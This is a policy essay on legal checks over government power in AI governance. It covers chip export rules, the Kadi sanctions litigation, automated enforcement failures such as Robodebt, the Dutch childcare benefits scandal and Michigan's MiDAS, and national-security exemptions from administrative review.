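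In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule. Seven Republican senators had warned in April that it would drive countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. The government withdrew the rule before it could have much effect, so nobody can say whether they were right. But as their objection implies, this kind of leverage depends on a lack of substitutes. Japanese banks had no substitute for New York and London in 1988, and chip controls will weaken as Chinese chips improve.

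The rule also raised a problem of accountability. An American official could decide whether a country outside the favoured group, such as India or Poland, could build a large data centre, even though people there had no vote in American elections.

### Who checks decisions made across borders

Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart use the term "global administrative law" for the mechanisms, principles and practices that help hold global administrative bodies to account. Its standards are familiar from the US Administrative Procedure Act: officials should be open about what they do, hear the people affected, give reasons, stay within their legal powers and submit to review. But it has no single statute and no general court. Kingsbury and colleagues described it in 2005 as an emerging field made up of scattered practices.

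The paper applies the idea to formal organisations, such as the UN Security Council, and to informal networks, such as the Basel Committee. It also includes national agencies when they carry out international rules or regulate activity abroad. Partnerships between governments and private groups count too, as do some private bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, which had issued more than 13,000 standards by 2005.

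Kingsbury and colleagues argue that international regulatory bodies make decisions that national law no longer controls. A government's representatives may settle the substance of a rule with their foreign counterparts before anyone at home sees a draft. The government could in theory refuse to adopt the rule, but Kingsbury and colleagues think that this formal step no longer gives a country much real independence.

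American banking suggests that national checks can still affect standards agreed internationally. In 2023 regulators proposed rules to apply the last part of the Basel Committee's response to the financial crisis. Banks opposed the rules in formal comments and a public campaign, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced large changes. The national check worked, but it worked for an industry with enough money for television advertisements. The network of government AI institutes that first met in November 2024 is informal in much the same way as the Basel Committee. If it agreed on a standard test of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry, each country could still take comments before making the test compulsory. Developers would almost certainly comment, while researchers and public-interest groups might not have the money to follow negotiations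 abroad.

International law can also force a national agency to listen to foreigners. The United States once banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fishermen to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted the aim but objected to how American officials applied the ban, partly because they had given exporting countries no hearing, no written reasons and no appeal. The United States changed its procedure, kept the ban and won the next case in 2001. A government that controls access to AI chips could offer hearings, written reasons and appeals to the countries it restricts. It may face little pressure to do so, since the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments to it.

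Kingsbury and colleagues raise the objection to their own project that better procedures might make international bodies look legitimate while leaving the most powerful countries in charge. They write that, to smaller developing countries, bodies such as the International Monetary Fund may already seem to govern on behalf of rich countries that face far less outside control. An international AI agency could easily have this problem, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China. If the agency published the reasons for its decisions, other countries would at least have something specific to object to.

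### Yassin Kadi's eleven years on a sanctions list

A dispute over terrorism sanctions tested how much such procedures can help one person. On 17 October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a resident of Saudi Arabia, as an associate of Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the EU did so two days later. Nobody showed him any evidence or told him the reasons. Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he challenged the EU regulation that implemented its decision.

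Kadi lost in 2005, when the EU's lower court decided that regulations of this kind were essentially immune from review, but he won on appeal in 2008. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013), the 2008 ruling established that EU courts must review all EU measures, including those that carry out Security Council resolutions. The judges annulled Kadi's listing because it violated his rights to defend himself and to have a court protect him.

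Kadi still did not get his money, as *The Kadi Saga as a Tale of 'Strict Observance' of International Law* (Larik, 2014) recounts. The court had left the freeze in force for three months so that the European Commission could correct its procedure. The Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons for listing him, received his objections and listed him again on 3 December 2008, the day the old measure expired. The lower court annulled the new listing in 2010, but an appeal by the Commission, the EU's Council and the United Kingdom kept the freeze in place.

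Meanwhile, in December 2009, the Security Council had created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. Brick Court Chambers (2013), a group of London barristers, describes this as a response to the European court's criticism. Years of requests from governments for fairer procedures also contributed. But the litigation clearly worried the UN, whose monitors warned before the 2008 judgment that a successful challenge could lead to others and "quickly erode enforcement" (quoted in Larik).

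The Security Council removed Kadi from its list on 5 October 2012, after he applied through the ombudsperson, and the EU released his assets a week later. The Court of Justice gave its final ruling in July 2013, after the sanctions on him had ended. It found that most of the stated reasons were detailed enough for him to answer, but that nobody had produced evidence to support them.

Larik concludes that a political decision freed Kadi's assets, and that the European courts never put the EU in breach of its duties to the UN. This is right about the order of events but probably understates what the courts achieved, because their rulings forced officials to give Kadi reasons and made it harder for the UN to offer no review of its own. US courts, however, rejected his constitutional claims, as the Charity & Security Network notes, so his protection against the same UN listing depended on where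 he sued.

The ombudsperson gathers information from governments, usually interviews the person concerned, and sends a report with a recommendation to the sanctions committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone from the sanctions list has taken effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the matter to the full Security Council. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) records 105 completed cases by March 2025, in which the committee granted 72 requests and refused 33. More than two-thirds of the requests succeeded, which suggests that the list contained many people who no longer belonged on it.

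The UN Office of the Ombudsperson reviews petitions for removal from only one sanctions list, the one for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Its *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) explains that a review considers whether there are grounds for the listing now, rather than whether there were grounds at the time, so a removal does not show that the committee was wrong to list the petitioner. The full report on each case stays confidential, though petitioners have been entitled to a redacted copy since 2024. According to the United Nations, Senegal and Uruguay called in 2016 for the office to cover other sanctions committees too.

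The office also depends on the organisation whose decisions it examines. In the office's 2025 report, the ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, said he had cancelled an interview because the UN had no money for the trip, and that he worked on a consultant's contract that depended on approval of the budget. Slow translations also delayed decisions. Malanjum's resignation took effect in October 2025.

If governments ever create an international body that can cut an AI developer off from advanced chips, its decisions will look much like sanctions listings. Much of the evidence would be secret, and the 2013 ruling offers a workable way to handle that. Officials cannot cite secrecy as a reason to withhold evidence from the judges. The judges decide whether the secrecy is justified, and if it is, the listed person may receive a summary instead. If officials still withhold evidence from the court, the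 judges decide the case without it. A developer could not wait eleven years for an answer, so the body would also need fixed deadlines like those Congress set for wartime price controls.

### Whether rivalry with China makes checks unaffordable

Many American officials believe that requiring hearings, disclosures and appeals for frontier AI would be too risky for the country. They argue that frontier AI may determine which country has the stronger military and economy, and that the American lead is only months. In their view, these procedures would slow only the United States, because Chinese leaders do not answer to independent courts or a parliamentary opposition, and published test results could show an adversary where American systems are weak. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) describes how this outlook has shifted the purpose of American policy from protecting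 the public against AI to strengthening the nation through it.

The argument is strongest against long delays before release. A country that is half a year ahead cannot hold back each new model for a year and expect to stay ahead in what its companies and armed forces can use. The argument is weaker against a 30-day review, which amounts to between a seventh and a quarter of the four-to-seven-month gap that the AI Security Institute measured. The actual loss is smaller because the developer can work on its next model during the review.

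Many checks apply to officials instead of developers, and these need not slow AI. An audit held after an order does not delay development. A quick appeal can even help a country compete by reversing an official's mistaken decision to stop a good product. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, and the company withdrew them from everyone because it could not comply reliably. Whatever the merits of that order, a mistaken one of the same kind would hurt an American developer more than a hearing would.

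Unchecked power can also weaken the security measures it is meant to serve. The UN's monitors feared that their sanctions would weaken because governments and courts were losing confidence in a list that nobody could contest. In aviation, foreign authorities had long relied on the FAA's judgment of American aircraft. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day and Europe soon followed, while the FAA waited until 13 March. European regulators then insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. Foreign governments would put little trust in American approval of a frontier model if they thought officials had approved it to win a race. Reddy notes that restrictions on access to American models have already increased other countries' interest in having their own AI.

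Secrecy can harm safety at home too. In 1983, Soviet engineers learned from tests that the emergency shutdown of a common type of reactor could briefly increase its power. The operators at Chernobyl did not know this when they pressed the shutdown button in April 1986. No independent Soviet regulator was strong enough to insist on a correction, and the press could not report the flaw. American checks did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, but Congress, the courts and reporters later made the causes public.

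Keeping particular weaknesses secret is often justified, but judges can examine evidence about them in private. The argument that competition with China rules out checks is therefore persuasive against slow approval systems that only one country adopts, but weak against audits, appeals and requirements to explain decisions.

Rivalry doesn't rule out international agreements. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1968 treaty that extended nuclear inspections. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a narrow agreement needs no new agency, but one with inspectors who could order a data centre to close would need an appeals office from the start, with a budget that the governments under inspection could not withhold.

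## Whether checks survive automated enforcement

An appeals office with a secure budget can still fail if the officials it reviews start making fifty times as many decisions. Until recently, officials could not do this because enforcement took people. Rates, a British accountant and Conservative council candidate, argues that limited time, money and staff were the only real restraint on regulators, and that AI removes it. Rates overlooks the courts, although their ability to restrain regulators also depends on how many cases reach them.

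### How scarce staff limit power

Enforcement discretion spares people from trivial charges. Rates gives the example of a driver who briefly reaches 31 miles per hour in a 30 zone. Discretion also keeps the courts' work manageable. Courts have roughly enough judges for the usual number of cases, and they can give a proper hearing to the few people who contest their charges.

Officials can also abuse discretion by sparing their friends. A government that fined every speeding driver would at least treat them alike, but easy detection doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, warns that pervasive surveillance could give police grounds to arrest almost anyone for something like jaywalking and leave them free to choose whom to arrest. An official who has evidence against everybody and can choose whom to target is more dangerous than one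 who must enforce the law evenly.

Automated enforcement can produce more appeals than a tribunal can hear. In a hypothetical case, an agency has $10 million a year and knows of 100,000 violations. Each case costs $5,000 in staff time, so the agency can bring 2,000 a year. If a fifth of the accused appeal, a tribunal receives 400 appeals. Software then cuts the cost of a case to $50, and the agency can bring all 100,000 for half its budget. At the same appeal rate, the tribunal receives 20,000 appeals. If it can hear 500 a year, it needs 40 years to hear them all.

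Mistakes multiply in the same way. An agency that accuses one innocent person for every twenty offenders would go from 100 such mistakes a year to 5,000. Full enforcement can also make a law much harsher without legislators voting to change it. When an offender has a 2% chance of a $5,000 fine, a violation costs $100 on average. When the fine is certain, a violation costs $5,000.

A check therefore has to grow with the power it checks, but fifty times as many cases don't always require fifty times as many judges. An auditor who draws 400 cases at random can estimate the agency's error rate to within about five percentage points, whether the agency brought 2,000 cases or 100,000. (The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the sample size. With 400 cases, it is at most 0.049, when p is one half.) One ruling that a method is unlawful can also settle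 every case that relied on it. Both checks work only if an outsider can order the audit or bring the case, and the agency obeys the result.

Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan have already automated large parts of benefit enforcement. Gilman (2026), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, groups the resulting scandals as harms of "robo-adjudication".

### Australia's Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office has employers' reports of earnings, but these often cover a whole year. Before 2015, staff at the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the earnings people had declared, and each year reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights. If the result was higher than the person had declared,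 they had to explain the difference or owe a debt.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between January and June, then lost their job and claimed benefits from July. Averaging those earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each one, including those when the student earned nothing and was entitled to benefits.

From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, which matched the number of files its staff had once reviewed in a year. A later royal commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how hard it was to respond. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Many letters went to old addresses.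 Only about 40% of people had made contact in trials in 2015, so officials could have predicted that most of the debts would arise because people didn't respond.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). An ordinary error rate is hard to give because some of these people may have owed something, but income averaging alone could not prove that any of them did. Several deaths, including suicides, have been linked to the debts.

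Many people noticed the problem. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of plainly wrong debts, and the country's main welfare organisation had written to the minister to explain the error. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, kept cancelling debts because averaging did not prove that people owed the money.

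None of this stopped the scheme. The department corrected the debts that the tribunal cancelled but kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal might have produced a ruling with wider effect, but the department did not bring one, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and accepted the department's assurances. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet. It did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

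Two people who sued in the Federal Court in 2019 ended the scheme. The department recalculated the first claimant's debt as zero, hoping to close the case before a judge could rule. But the lawsuit led officials to ask the Solicitor-General for advice, and he told them that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. The scheme had lasted more than four years, almost three of them after the newspaper reports.

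Compensation has taken much longer. A first settlement in 2021 paid A$112 million. The royal commission then uncovered documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen, and in June 2026 the court approved a further A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. The New Daily (2026) reported that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it. The court expects the last payments in July 2028. Ministers had expected Robodebt and related measures to save A$1.7 billion. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) put the scheme's net cost at about A$565 million, not counting the second settlement.

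### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare and settles the amount later. In 2013, after news that gangs had claimed Dutch benefits for people living in Bulgaria, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. The authority used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and gave officials no reason for a high score. A special team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency.

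The heaviest penalties came from the authority's reading of the law. If parents could not document a small part of their own contribution, it demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years. Many of the most ruinous demands were therefore correct under the law as judges then read it, so an error rate would leave out much of the harm. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

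Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented parents from one agency in Eindhoven, began to see the pattern in about 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of those families, and one of the authority's lawyers advised managers to compensate them, but the managers did not act on the advice. Members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions and received incomplete answers, while journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what the authority had left out.

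In October 2019, six years after the crackdown began, the Council of State abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the government, parliament and the courts had failed these families, and the cabinet resigned the next month. More judges would not have helped parents much before 2019, because the judges agreed with the tax authority.

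### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened its automated system, MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that employers reported wages by the quarter and the software spread them evenly over the weeks, even if a claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. A mismatch triggered a multiple-choice questionnaire, which claimants had ten days to answer. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led automatically to a finding of fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

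The questionnaires went to online accounts, which people who had gone back to work had little reason to open. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an earlier ruling in the same dispute, recounts that in many cases no human took part in the finding, and that the software flagged claimants without giving a reason. The state could then take money from wages and tax refunds and impose penalties of up to four times the overpayment.

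Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early state review of some of the fraud findings put the error rate at 93%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the complete figures. The agency reversed 85% of 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator, or about 44,000 in all. The agency concluded that in most of these cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so the software had often found a real overpayment and then wrongly inferred intent.

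Only 4,955 other cases had gone through appeals. Together with the cases in the review, about 7% of the accused appealed, far fewer than the fifth in the invented example. Innocent people may not appeal because they never see the notice or don't understand it, so a tribunal can have a manageable workload even when most of an agency's decisions are wrong.

Michigan stopped the automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months. U.S. Representative Sander Levin pressed the state to re-examine all of the cases instead of a selection. He also wanted an audit of the penalty fund, which had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016. The legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget.

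The victims' claim for damages took seven years. The Michigan Supreme Court first had to decide whether they had sued in time. It then ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that they could seek money for a violation of their constitutional rights, and the State of Michigan (2022) announced a settlement that October.

### What came from the technology

All three systems were much simpler than current AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper. The table separates faults in the software and data from rules and decisions that people were responsible for.

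| System | Faults in software or data | Faults in law or management |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Sometimes deleted declared income; counted earnings twice when employers' names did not match | Averaging; treating silence as proof; going ahead without the change in the law that lawyers had called for |
| Dutch childcare benefits | A model that linked nationality to risk and gave no reasons | Full repayment for small gaps in records; incomplete answers to parliament |
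| MiDAS | Standard questions that could not establish what a person had intended | Averaging; treating silence as fraud; very high penalties |

Management caused most of the harm, and automation spread it to far more people. A current language model could have prevented many individual errors by reading payslips, writing to employers and explaining debts in plain words, but it could not have corrected a minister's savings target. It might also have made the central flaw harder for outsiders to find, whereas they could see what was wrong with averaging.

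The legal scholar Danielle Citron described part of this problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Programmers who translate a law into code can change what it means without the notice and comment that a new rule would require. Colorado's benefits system, for example, contained more than 900 incorrect rules. Citron proposed that automated systems keep an audit trail showing which rules and facts produced each decision, that agencies let outsiders inspect and test the code, and that hearing officers explain how much they relied on the computer.

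Citron also criticised the test that American courts use to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, which weighs the benefit of an extra safeguard against its cost. Hiring an expert to examine software looks far too expensive if the only benefit is one family's food stamps. But an error the expert finds may affect thousands of other families, so a court should count the benefit to them too.

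### Developers and users

American agencies now use AI on a much larger scale. The official federal inventory lists more than 3,600 uses, and agencies class about one in eight of them as high-impact. Under White House rules from April 2025, that label covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems in advance, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The inventory lists each use once, however many decisions it affects, so a system like Robodebt would be a single entry.

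Overseeing frontier AI developers involves far fewer decisions. If an agency supervised ten companies and sent each one an order every month, courts would hear at most 120 disputes a year, and all of the companies could afford lawyers. Software could help officials understand a safety report, but it would add little to their power to coerce, because a small staff could already enforce orders against every developer. The dangers are the long-standing ones of ignorance, regulatory capture and favouritism.

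Monitoring the people who use AI would be much more like Robodebt. There are hundreds of millions of them, and their conversations are already in a form that software can search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100 million users are planning an attack, and a tool flags 90 of them but also flags one in every 10,000 innocent users. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the users it flagged would be planning an attack.

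Oversight of AI developers could turn into surveillance of their users if the law required companies to report suspicious customers. American banks already have to report suspicious transactions, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The law forbids banks from telling customers about these reports, so customers have no chance to correct mistakes. Hadfield's proposed register of AI agents carries a similar risk, because a list that helps fraud victims find whom to sue could also help police identify who uses which agent. Congress could keep developer oversight separate from user surveillance by barring an AI safety agency from obtaining identifiable users' records without a court order.

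### Human review

The most common proposal is to have a person approve each penalty. Michigan provides a rough test. The agency reversed 85% of the computer's findings but only 44% of those that an investigator had also handled, though the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Even so, 44% is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The agency's own rules caused some of the errors. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72% of the reversals up to that point to the use of averaged wages. An investigator who followed the agency's rule on averaging wages would have made the same mistake as the computer.

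Reviewers may also defer to the computer over their own judgment, a tendency that an article in Just Security calls automation bias. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999), students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some with only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Green would require agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it.

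Serious review also restores some of the limit on enforcement that automation removed. If a reviewer in the invented agency spent two hours on each case at $75 an hour, each case would cost $200 instead of $50, and the budget would cover 50,000 cases instead of 100,000. That limit might be a good thing, but an agency under pressure to save money will prefer a reviewer who spends two minutes on each case.

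When software flags cases faster than staff can review them, the delay can hurt people. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a state audit found about 800,000 open fraud investigations at the Michigan agency in December 2022, and the agency had not paid the claims in nearly 80% of them. Human review protects claimants who are waiting only if the agency has to keep paying them until someone has examined their case.

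### Notice and appeal before penalties

Robodebt and MiDAS both gave some form of notice, so a legal duty to notify is not enough. The notice has to reach the person and explain the accusation. An unanswered letter should lead to another attempt or a human inquiry, never to a finding of guilt. The US Supreme Court adopted a version of this rule in *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), which held that when a certified letter about unpaid tax comes back unclaimed, the state must take further reasonable steps, if any are practicable, before it sells the house.

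The timing of a check matters as much as its wording. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. An agency that keeps collecting during a dispute has little reason to resolve it quickly, even though the person may be unable to pay rent. Pausing collection would give the agency a reason to avoid delay. Some people would appeal only to gain time, but deciding weak appeals quickly would limit that.

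An appeal also needs someone with the power to change the result. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained that Australian reviewers of automated assessments could only order another assessment, and the system then made the decision again. If that is right, reviewers can do little about a system that makes the same error every time.

### Caps on automated penalties

A cap on the size of automated fines limits the harm from each mistake, but few people will spend a day contesting a $50 fine. An agency that wrongly fined a million people $50 each would collect $50 million with little resistance.

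A cap on the number of cases would work better against this. A law could let an agency expand an automated system only after an independent auditor had checked a random sample of its decisions and found few errors. Robodebt grew from about 1,000 people in a limited trial to 20,000 notices a week, although nobody had properly evaluated the trials. In Michigan, a sample of 200 computer-only findings would have shown an error rate within about five percentage points of 85%, and the state could have stopped after a few weeks instead of 22 months.

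People disagree about which offences to automate, but the two proposals below are compatible because searching for evidence is different from punishing someone automatically. Tokson would let police search recorded video only after someone has reported a crime, perhaps only for certain serious crimes. Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, would confine automated legal orders to harmless administration. A sensible law could limit the most intrusive searches to serious crimes and automatic penalties to minor, easily proved breaches, such as filing a form late.

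Legislators should also reconsider old penalties before software begins to enforce them. Rates recommends simpler rules, since a machine that applies a regulation every time will penalize people for breaking rules that nobody quite understood. Lower fines would also help. In the invented example, a $100 fine on every offender would cost offenders as much on average as a $5,000 fine on one in fifty.

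None of these limits will last if the government depends on the money. Michigan's legislature was spending the penalties, and Australia's cabinet had put Robodebt's expected savings in its budget. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* finds that Australia's later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about such structural causes. Its author, Terry Carney, is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the government to seek outside legal advice in 2018. Paying penalties into a fund that neither the agency nor the legislature can spend freely would remove one reason to ignore errors.

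### Matching tools for courts and defendants

Cheap AI could help people answer an accusation as easily as an agency makes one. It could explain the notice, find the missing payslips and draft an appeal. This would correct more errors but also increase the tribunal's workload. In the invented example, if the share of people who appealed rose from a fifth to three-fifths, the tribunal would receive 60,000 appeals instead of 20,000.

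The tribunal would then need tools of its own. Günther (2026) argues in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that if governments use AI to apply the law to AI, that second system needs regulation too, perhaps by a third. This regress is less troubling for a tribunal whose software only sorts appeals. The software could group appeals that raise the same issue, and a judge could hear one from each group and apply the ruling to the rest. Staff could check the sorting by reading a sample of the appeals.

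Defendants also need access to the system used to accuse them. Penney and Schneier point out that people charged with drunk driving have struggled for years to inspect the software in breath-testing machines, even though courts have found serious flaws in some of the machines. A large AI model is harder to inspect than a breathalyser, so testing it repeatedly may be more useful than reading its code. A defendant's expert could change one fact at a time, such as the defendant's nationality, and see whether the result changes.

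Tools can find patterns in agencies' decisions only if the decisions are published. If the Australian tribunal's rulings on Robodebt had been public, a simple search would have shown that they repeatedly raised the same objection to averaging. The royal commission recommended publishing important first-level decisions, making the rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and considering a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted the proposal for an audit body, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, but The New Daily published an article in April 2026 complaining that the body still did not exist.

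Someone also has to pay for the extra appeals. Suppose that, even with good software, each appeal in the invented example costs the tribunal $500. The 20,000 appeals would cost $10 million, or $100 for every case the agency brings. If the agency had to pay $100 into the tribunal's budget for each new case, the tribunal could grow as fast as the enforcement it reviews.

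## What happens to checks when AI is controlled through national-security powers

A well-funded tribunal can restrain an agency only if the law lets people bring cases to it. Most of the legal rights Americans use against agencies come from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which does not cover everything the government does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of the world's most capable AI models under a law that is almost entirely exempt from the APA.

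The *Administrative Procedure Act* exempts rules involving "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States" from notice and comment. Officials have read this exemption broadly. In a determination quoted by NAFSA, an association for international education, the State Department declared that all federal efforts to control the transfer of goods, services, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. Courts need not agree, and even where the exemption applies, they can still review whether a rule is arbitrary.

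Export-control law removes that safeguard as well. The US Code exempts what officials do under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, hearings, licences and judicial review. A company therefore cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to demand a comment period, a hearing, a warning before it loses a licence, or a ruling on whether an order was arbitrary. The main exception is that officials must hold a hearing before they impose a civil penalty, but this does not help a company that obeys an export order and wants to challenge it.

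The previous export law, from 1979, contained the same exemption. According to the National Academies Press, it was the only major export-control statute not subject to judicial review under the APA. But it did include a statement by Congress that export rules should go out in draft for public comment where practicable, according to the US Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. The corresponding section of the 2018 law has no such statement. It requires the president to notify two congressional committees before changing the export regulations, but a letter to a single company does not change them.

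Some review is still available. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a dismissed CIA employee could not use the APA to contest the director's judgment but could still claim a violation of the Constitution. Courts can also hear claims that officials acted outside any power Congress gave them, though these rarely succeed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeals and Judicial Review* provides for an appeal within the Commerce Department to the under secretary who runs the export bureau.

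### Atomic energy, 1946 to 1974

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after the APA. It gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and of the plants that produced it. Information about making weapons or nuclear fuel was secret from its creation unless the commission released it. Mark and Scher treat the act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, and suggest that its secrecy may have helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

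Since the public could not watch the commission, Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, to do so. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could write legislation, which joint committees usually cannot do. The committee used these powers in 1956, when the commission's safety advisers reported that they could not yet say whether a proposed reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and kept the report from the public. The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, protested publicly, and in 1957 Congress required the commission to publish such reports and hold public hearings on reactor licences.

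But the committee also wanted nuclear power to succeed and became one of the industry's strongest supporters. A 1954 law had opened reactors to private companies and required the commission both to promote the industry and to regulate its safety. In 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the commission's narrow reading of the National Environmental Policy Act made "a mockery" of that law. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts testified that they had doubts about emergency cooling systems. The 1973 oil crisis gave Congress another reason for change, because it wanted an agency that would develop every kind of energy. In October 1974 Congress split the commission, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to a separate agency.

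Secrecy also protected the commission from embarrassment. In April 1947 an official wrote a memo instructing staff to classify documents about experiments on humans if their release might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In some of these experiments, doctors working for the atomic programme had injected hospital patients with plutonium. The memo did not become public until the 1990s.

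### Intelligence agencies, 1947 to 1978

Congress created the CIA in 1947, and Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA) by a secret memorandum in 1952. A few senior members of Congress were supposed to oversee both agencies but asked them very little. Senator Leverett Saltonstall said in 1956 that there was information he personally "would rather not have." That year the Senate voted 59 to 27 against creating a joint committee on intelligence modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

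In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The next month the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate. The committee found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters, that telegraph companies had been handing over copies of international telegrams since 1945, and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King Jr.'s reputation. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required officials to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence.

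| Power | Check | Years from power to check |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946 | 0 |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | Public safety reports and licence hearings, 1957 | 11 |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | Separate safety regulator, 1974 | 28 |
| CIA, 1947 | Permanent Senate intelligence committee, 1976 | 29 |
| CIA, 1947 | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1978 | 31 |

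The longest delay among the civilian agencies was seventeen years. The delay was longer for the security agencies, mainly because people whose letters the CIA had opened did not know it and so could not complain. Congress passed the surveillance law less than four years after the press exposed the spying, but the court it created met in secret and usually heard only the government. In 2013 newspapers revealed that the court had been approving the bulk collection of Americans' phone records for seven years.

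### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies must create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

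The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, and the order creates no right enforceable in court. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window, and that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony after technology leaders objected. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version.

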